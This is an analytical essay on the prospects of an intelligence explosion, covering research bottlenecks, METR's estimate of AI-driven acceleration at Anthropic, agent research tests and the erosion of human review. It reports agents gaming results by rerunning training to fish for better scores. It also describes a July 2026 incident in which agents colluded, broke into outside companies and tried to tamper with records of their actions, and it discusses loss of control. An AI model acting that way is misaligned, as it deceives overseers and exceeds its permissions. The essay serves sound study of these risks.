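Compute could also limit progress because better algorithms may help less when training runs are small. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models but only 1.5 in small ones. In an extreme case, a model's capability would equal its training compute multiplied by either its algorithm quality or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With a training compute of 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 would double capability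 from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 would add nothing. In that case, a laboratory that automated its research might discover excellent algorithms years before it had enough chips to benefit from them.

The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, but companies may not be able to pay for that growth much longer. A research budget that started at 1% of a country's output and tripled every year would exceed the country's entire output within five years. If spending has to slow before AI can take over research, progress could slow too.

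### Tasks that resist automation

The economist Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies most of the estimates of r, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In AI research, the weak links would be the tasks that AI can't do or speed up.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 10 of them go to work that AI cannot speed up. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3 times. If AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, a speedup of about 9.2 times. Doing the rest a million times faster would save less than one more day, because the project cannot take less than 10 days.

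This argument limits the speedup, but the limit may be too high to keep progress gradual. Even a nearly tenfold speedup would amount to an intelligence explosion. The speedup would stay below twofold only if half of the work were impossible for AI to shorten.

The maximum speedup also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. If the share of work that can't be automated falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum rises from 10 times to 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. The models by Tadepalli and by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues both allow for this, so hard tasks don't rule out an explosion in either. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard, or on how much those tasks would slow down the others. The last few percent could be much harder than the rest, especially if they involve judging which research directions are worth years of work.

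Cunningham and colleagues think progress is likely to come in "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of a system than others. If two parts of a system each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, total compute use falls only by about half, and further work on that part saves almost nothing. Some parts also have natural limits. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's potential, further improvements can at most double its speed. A sudden acceleration could therefore fade within months, once AI had used up the improvements it was good at finding.

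### Waiting for results

If each generation of AI needs a new training run, and each run takes three months or more, a company can't get through more than about four generations a year, however good its automated researchers are. Progress could still be fast if each generation were a much bigger step than the last, but researchers would have fewer chances to learn from a full-size model before designing the next one.

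Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this. A company can keep improving a model after its initial training, which takes less time than starting again. It can also use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. If the company used a tenfold gain in efficiency to build the same model faster, rather than a better one, a three-month run would take about nine days on the same chips. It is unclear how far either approach can go, and there is no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow an explosion. Long runs are a firmer obstacle to literally infinite growth, because they set a minimum for Ord's generation time.

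Smaller experiments cause delays too. Suppose a researcher spends four days planning and programming an experiment and then waits three days for the result. An automated researcher that does the planning and programming ten times faster cuts the cycle from 7 days to 3.4, which only about doubles the pace. Even if that work took no time, each cycle would still take three days.

Adding researchers helps only if they can work at the same time. A thousand week-long experiments that don't depend on each other can all finish in a week, given enough chips. If each one depends on the result of the one before, they take 19 years. Philip Trammell's July 2026 paper on parallelization is about this kind of limit. A lab could run likely follow-up experiments before the first results came in, but most would turn out to be unnecessary, and compute would again become the constraint.

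Large groups of AI agents may also waste much of their effort. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and compute a company puts into a problem, the more effort is duplicated or lost. It accepts that AI models are getting much better at each narrow task involved in building a leading model, but expects the difficulty of combining those tasks to keep overall progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam is similarly sceptical of what large groups of agents can achieve. If this is right, the millions of automated researchers that OpenAI could run would achieve less than their number suggests.

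### Data where feedback is slow

AI models learned much of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that are more capable than they are.

In mathematics and programming, companies have largely got around this problem. A model attempts a task, a computer checks the answer, and the model learns from the result. This works less well where checking is slow, expensive or unreliable. A biologist may have to wait months to find out whether an idea was right, and a faster AI system would have to wait too.

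Researchers disagree about how serious the data shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. They think the gain from filtering internet text may be a one-off, but that companies can expand the supply of data for later stages of training, and that AI could help produce it. They also cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms get more out of existing data, which would make data less of a constraint.

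An intelligence explosion depends most on whether AI research itself gives quick feedback. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that it does. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), quotes Patel's comparison with mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects the same persistence and knack for connecting ideas from different fields to work on AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

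Both could be right about different parts of the work. A computer can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but testing whether a new training method works at full scale requires a full-size run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might advance quickly in programming, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms, but much more slowly in less tidy fields. Discoveries in the fast fields could also spread to the others, for example if AI found a way to train models with far fewer examples.

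### Slow spread through the economy

Even if AI became superhuman quickly, its effects could arrive gradually. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a longer case for this and argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention.

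In medicine, for example, AI may discover promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to find out whether a drug is safe. Kapoor and colleagues think these delays could be shortened, and want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work faster.

So far, the economic effects of AI have been small compared with the advances in the technology. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers are about firms with today's AI, so they are weak evidence about what firms would do with AI that could replace an expert.

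In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates the delay between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Personal computers were invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most jobs used them, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage.

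Alexander thinks AI could shorten the delay by handling its own adoption. Firms that adopted computers had to hire technicians and security experts, but a capable AI system could set itself up and plan staff training. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay, and it accounts for nearly all the probability he gives to a delay of more than ten years.

None of this prevents an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. Alexander's median estimate is four years from AI that can do most knowledge work to AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human experts, and ten years for the first kind to spread. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before firms have finished adopting human-level AI.

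Slow adoption could still hold back capability indirectly. AI companies need money for chips, and customers who adopt AI slowly bring in less revenue. The effect is weak for now because most of the companies' budgets come from investors rather than customers. It would grow stronger if investors became unwilling to keep waiting for returns.

### The case against an imminent explosion

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) brings several of these limits together. Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

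His estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Gaining one point takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. If research effort and efficiency grow at the same rate, as the model assumes based on past data, a one-point gain has to make research at least 15% more productive to sustain the loop, or each gain will lead to a smaller one.

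Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to this threshold by comparing two Claude models released since February 2025 that are 16 points apart. The evidence for any speedup was inconclusive at the start of this period, but by the end Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below it.

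The result depends heavily on the size of the speedup and how fast software efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they list estimates as high as tenfold. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own speedup at between 1.4 and 2 times. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be under Cunningham and colleagues' model, with the other inputs unchanged. A value of 1 or less means the loop is already strong enough.

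| Speedup from AI over the 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold | Efficiency grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Only the most pessimistic combination falls within Naam's range. But the speedups are for people's own tasks, and labour is only part of what research needs, so the real gaps are probably wider than the table shows. Naam's conclusion that the loop is too weak today seems right under most of these assumptions, but his figure of five to ten times seems less certain.

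The table also shows an average over the past two years, and the loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. If they are right, we can't assume the loop will still be weak in 2028 just because it is weak in 2026.

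Naam also argues, in Smith's summary, that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more money and compute, and that there is no sign yet that progress is speeding up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support the point about resources. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has cost more than the last.

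The claim that progress is not accelerating has held up least well. In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Smith cautions that the report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability. The argument that progress is becoming more expensive is harder to answer. Automated researchers could greatly reduce a company's labour costs, but it would still have to pay for experiments. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

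Ege Erdil, whose estimate for computer chess put r below 1, also expects a longer path, largely because of limits on compute. He thinks software and hardware have advanced together because researchers needed ever more compute to discover and test new methods, so a huge automated workforce on the same chips would soon run out of useful experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also list him among the researchers who think a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back.

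The best reply to Erdil is that past researchers had little reason to use fewer experiments, because compute kept getting cheaper and skilled people were scarce. With millions of automated researchers and a fixed number of chips, a laboratory would have a strong reason to get more from each experiment, and we can't tell from the historical record how well it would succeed. A laboratory could test this today by giving some teams much more AI labour but no extra compute, and checking whether the improvements they found still worked in its largest models.

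## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

The best public evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026, summary).

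Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where people can define success in advance and check for it. METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work.

### Measuring the pace

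The public part of the estimate is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
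| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one. This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also has to convert the share of tasks a model solves into a measure of ability. Going from 80% to 90% is a bigger gain if the last tasks are much harder than the rest, and nobody knows exactly how much harder they are. Different assumptions about this produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

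METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores showed, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 the less reliable figure. Fairly slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

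Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding scores from Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He says this made it hard to argue, as a sceptic could from public models alone, that Anthropic made one big jump with its Claude Mythos model and otherwise carried on at the old rate. METR did not test the unreleased models itself but relied on Anthropic's records, including the date on which each model became available to most employees, which may be well before its public release.

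### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the guess substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was the biggest. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

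According to Brinsa, one researcher interviewed said that programming a single idea used to take up to two days, so staff skipped some experiments, and that they now test many more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". So the speedup so far comes mainly from people working faster with AI, rather than from AI working alone.

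Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities partway through the work.

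In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and technology committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused. White's letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

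It isn't clear which way Anthropic's interests would bias the number. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to look fast. But Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Saying it has crossed that threshold would be a serious admission. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the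 company's early-warning threshold.

### Why 1.7 times faster progress is more than 1.7 times the productivity

A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. METR's figures therefore imply that AI has raised the overall pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it was, which is also the number Lifland and colleagues use. The gain in each researcher's productivity would have to be several times larger than this gain in pace.

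Ajeya Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted text. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better software. AI assistance speeds up only the software part. Suppose each part used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. At 1.7 times that pace, the total is 3.4 units. Compute still contributes one, so software has to contribute 2.4.

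Software progress depends on both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other (the case where σ is 1), software progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. So researchers have to work about 5.8 times faster (2.4²) to make software progress 2.4 times faster. The table shows the same calculation for a full doubling of progress, and for the case where software used to account for two thirds of progress instead of half.

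| Speedup of overall progress | Software's past share of progress | Speedup of software progress | Speedup of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Two thirds | 2.05 times | 4.2 times |
| 1.7 times | Half | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | Two thirds | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 times | Half | 3 times | 9 times |

Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she thinks the true figure today may be about ten. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. She compares a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring could not achieve this, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

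If METR's estimate is right, it is also evidence against the strictest bottleneck view. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited research labour could at most double research effort, which is slightly less than any row of the table requires.

In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to the speedup of 10 that Cotra calculates. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it found that software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse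 and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The similarity between the poll result and Cotra's figure is therefore weak support for either.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's figures for code are the most dramatic. In an October securities filing, it said Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It had earlier reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

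Thomas Kwa, also of METR, estimated how much eight times the code might increase research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The factor stays between 2.7 and 3 whether coding and other work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers shift toward other work and spend only about 17% of their time on code, so AI must have made coding 23 times faster to produce eight times as much. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend 83% of their time on code, and a speedup of about five is enough.

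The quality of the code matters much more. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, Kwa's estimate falls to around two. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page showing how a project's parts depend on each other. Kwa settles on a speedup of about 2.5 but warns that some colleagues disagree.

That figure for the spring is well below the four to nine times that Cotra's reasoning requires for the autumn. The October filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times its 2024 level. Kwa's square-root rule would convert that to a speedup of nearly seven, within that range. But a more than fivefold rise in a single quarter more likely means that lines of code have stopped tracking useful work.

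Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate was 26% for August 2026, up from less than 1% earlier in the year. Anthropic's own models produce the ratings behind this estimate, so it depends on how well they can judge who led a piece of work.

OpenAI published similar data in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before, but the company expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures. People still set its priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also announced there that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March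 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research division was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究*, describes this as three AI colleagues standing beside each researcher. An agent that runs day and night logs three workdays every 24 hours, so the figure is also equivalent to roughly one agent per researcher running continuously, whether or not it gets anything useful done. The median researcher used about $600 worth of tokens a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

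OpenAI's follow-up in November included success rates, which are more informative. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

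### Tests of whole research projects

All these figures are for AI used as an assistant, and an explosion would require AI to do much more of the work. Two tests in 2026 gave AI agents an entire research problem, and the agents did badly in both.

The first comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which an agent must invent a new way to improve a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It chose a paper that neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen, cut the agents off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

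GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the two methods at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their notes show they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone using such agents for research would have to check all their work, which would offset some of the time saved.

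Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, so the test could no longer show whether they could invent anything. They still fell short of the original result, so carrying out a known idea was evidently hard for them too. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments.

In the other test, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer each question, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Most earlier tests had used narrow tasks with easily checked answers. The newsletter post *AI agents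 can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such tasks leave out much of what researchers do.

These tests are small, with one research problem in Epoch's and two in the other. They also set a high bar by comparing the models with human work that had already succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try don't work either, and neither test gave a human team the same problem and budget. The companies' best internal models may be well ahead of the ones tested. Owen and Bye add that the latest models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

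The failures are consistent with METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace of research while people still choose every direction, as long as AI does enough of the other work. But the failures make it harder to assume that the pace will keep rising.

### A year to superintelligence?

Cotra writes in the subtitle of a post that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". METR has already measured one doubling of the pace, and if the self-improvement loop has started, the next doubling will take less time.

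A simple calculation shows how the date can come out so early. Suppose the pace of progress rose smoothly from its old level in October 2025 to twice that in October 2026, and each further unit of progress raises the pace by the same percentage. This is the growth equation from earlier with p above zero. The pace then doubles each time the field makes as much progress as it would have made in 1.4 years at the old rate. The table compares this with a pace that stays at twice the old one.

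| Date | Pace if it compounds | Progress since October 2026 if it compounds | Progress if the pace stays at 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 4 times | 1.4 years' worth | 1 year's worth |
| July 2027 | 8 times | 2.8 years' worth | 1.5 years' worth |
| End of August 2027 | 16 times | 4.2 years' worth | 1.8 years' worth |
| October 2027 | Infinite | Unlimited | 2 years' worth |

Something would stop the curve before October 2027, and whether AI became superintelligent before it stopped would depend on how much progress superintelligence requires. The forecast depends on the speedup compounding, meaning that each improvement in AI raises research productivity by enough to more than offset diminishing returns. Cotra calls this a reasonable default. But it is a demanding assumption, because by her own account of those returns, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold research at its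 new pace.

METR's published numbers cannot show whether the pace rose gradually or stepped up suddenly and then held steady. The 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, and either pattern would produce it. Internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump, but a lasting change can still be steady. Mowshowitz reads METR as having observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell how hard METR looked or how much it found.

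AI progress has sped up before without becoming a runaway process. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. This speedup came from a new technique rather than from AI doing research. METR's baseline period starts at almost the same time, so its twofold speedup comes on top of the one Epoch AI found.

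The recent acceleration still surprised people who study it. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, the chance of reaching 1.7 times by November was under 4%. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after the report.

Data from 2027 should show whether the gain compounds, though probably not before the summer. In the example, the two paths differ by only 0.4 years' worth of progress in April, which is small compared with METR's uncertainty. By July, one path has made nearly twice as much progress as the other. To detect the difference, METR or another evaluator would need scores for internal models and the dates when employees first used them. It would also need harder tests, because models are nearing the maximum scores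 on Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

If the pace stayed near two, that would be evidence against an explosion in 2027, but AI might still be getting more useful, just fast enough to offset harder problems. Measuring researchers' productivity with timed experiments instead of emoji polls could distinguish this from a real plateau.

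If the speedup comes from AI doing research, other companies with similar models should speed up too, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers should rise. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google reports in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

The earliest sign of continued acceleration may be the kind of work AI takes over. Cutting the time to program an experiment from two days to an hour is a large gain, but a laboratory can make it only once. For the pace to keep doubling, AI would have to take on the work people still do, above all choosing what to try and recognising when a result is real. Epoch plans to repeat its test, and using a method the models have never seen would measure directly whether AI can do this work. If agents still recover about 15% of the human gain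 in late 2027, the acceleration of 2026 will look more like a one-off effect of faster programming. If they match the human method and report their results honestly, Cotra's assumption will be much harder to dismiss.

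## Would humans stay in the loop, and does speed change the outcome?

People's role in AI research has been shrinking for years, and what remains is choosing what to try and judging whether a result is real. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, traces this change inside the company. Until 2023, its staff wrote all their own code. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and later they let coding agents edit whole files. Now they give agents hours of work, which the agents can pass on to other agents. If the trend continues, people's role will go through roughly four stages.

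| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Answers questions and writes short pieces of code | Nearly all the research, including checking what the AI wrote |
| Delegation | Completes whole tasks, such as programming and running an experiment | Set the tasks and check the results |
| Direction only | Designs, runs and interprets experiments | Choose the problems and decide which results to trust |
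| No necessary role | Designs, trains and tests its own successor | Nothing that the research depends on, though they may still supervise it |

The leading companies are mostly at the delegation stage, but one experiment from April 2026 reached the next stage. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a problem with a numerical score is unusually easy to hand over to agents. The result also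 did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

To test whether AI could set direction too, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point, asked what they would do next, and had another model, which was shown the outcome, judge the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. AI therefore seems more useful for now as a second opinion than as a replacement, because nobody knows in advance whether the researcher's choice is a good one.

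But AI may not need great judgment to drive most progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that researchers spend the time in between making systems bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that kind of work. On this view, people could keep the most prestigious part of the job and still have little influence on the pace of progress.

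People can also stay in the loop in name only. If agents submit a thousand changes a day and one engineer has eight hours to approve them, that leaves about 29 seconds for each change. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise needed to notice a problem.

### The pressure to drop human review

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. The work around the reviewers has sped up, so a company now gains more by removing them.

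Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes an hour to review it. Skipping the review saves a ninth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If AI writes the same change in ten minutes, the review takes 60 of the 70 minutes, and skipping it makes the process seven times faster. A company that kept its reviewers while a competitor dropped them could fall behind quickly.

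Companies can automate the review instead of skipping it. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Those bugs had reached users despite the checks in place at the time, so catching them is a real gain. But the test didn't measure how many bugs people catch that the AI would miss, and a company would need to know that before removing human reviewers.

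Companies have selfish reasons to keep humans in the loop. The agents in Epoch AI's research test knowingly inflated their results, and a company that trusted such results could waste months of compute. Review also adds little delay to long steps. A day spent checking the plan for a three-month training run adds about 1% to the schedule. So companies will probably stop reviewing small code changes first and decisions about large training runs last. But by the time humans review only those large decisions, they may be relying on evidence that only AI systems have gathered and checked.

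An incident in July 2026 gave companies another reason for caution. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that OpenAI paused its own model training. Human oversight failed to prevent the break-ins, so having people in charge is not enough by itself.

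### What a fast transition would change

A fast transition would make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely to arrive soon. Chan and colleagues think it could bring forward medical cures and new manufacturing methods by years or decades. Delay also harms people who need those cures. The Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

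The first of the three risks Chan and colleagues describe is that AI abilities grow faster than society can adapt. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. Dangerous uses could therefore speed up more than the defences against them, especially if a model that can help design viruses arrives before adequate safeguards do.

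The second risk is losing control of the AI systems. An AI that builds its successors could pass on its flaws, or deliberately corrupt every later system. At today's pace, people might notice a strange habit in one model and fix it in the next. In a fast transition, several generations may appear before anyone finishes investigating the first. Ord adds that if each release is a much bigger jump than the last, society may never get to learn from moderately powerful AI that causes moderate harm.

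The third is that nobody can check the power of whoever is ahead. Courts, rival companies and other countries can restrain an actor only if it cannot vastly outthink them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If everyone advanced ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, that gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. A state that expected a rival to gain such a lead might attack first. A leader who could automate the work of soldiers and officials would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

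William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a sufficiently capable AI won't always be able to sort out these problems later, because some decisions will come early and be hard to reverse. Even excellent AI advice may arrive too late to change them. These include decisions about new weapons, the legal status of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, and who gets to claim resources in space.

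There are good reasons to think a fast transition would be less dangerous than this suggests. AI could speed up safety research too, and the April experiment was safety research. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mainly with software, so defence might keep up. AI may also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people time to prepare. If new abilities spread quickly to other companies and countries, no one would keep a decisive lead for long.

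These arguments are strongest where defence is digital and quick to check. Safety research only partly fits that description. A computer can confirm that a patch closes a security hole, but nobody yet has a reliable way to use AI to oversee more capable AI. Chan and colleagues report that recent models have become harder to oversee, so safety research could grow quickly while confidence in it does not.

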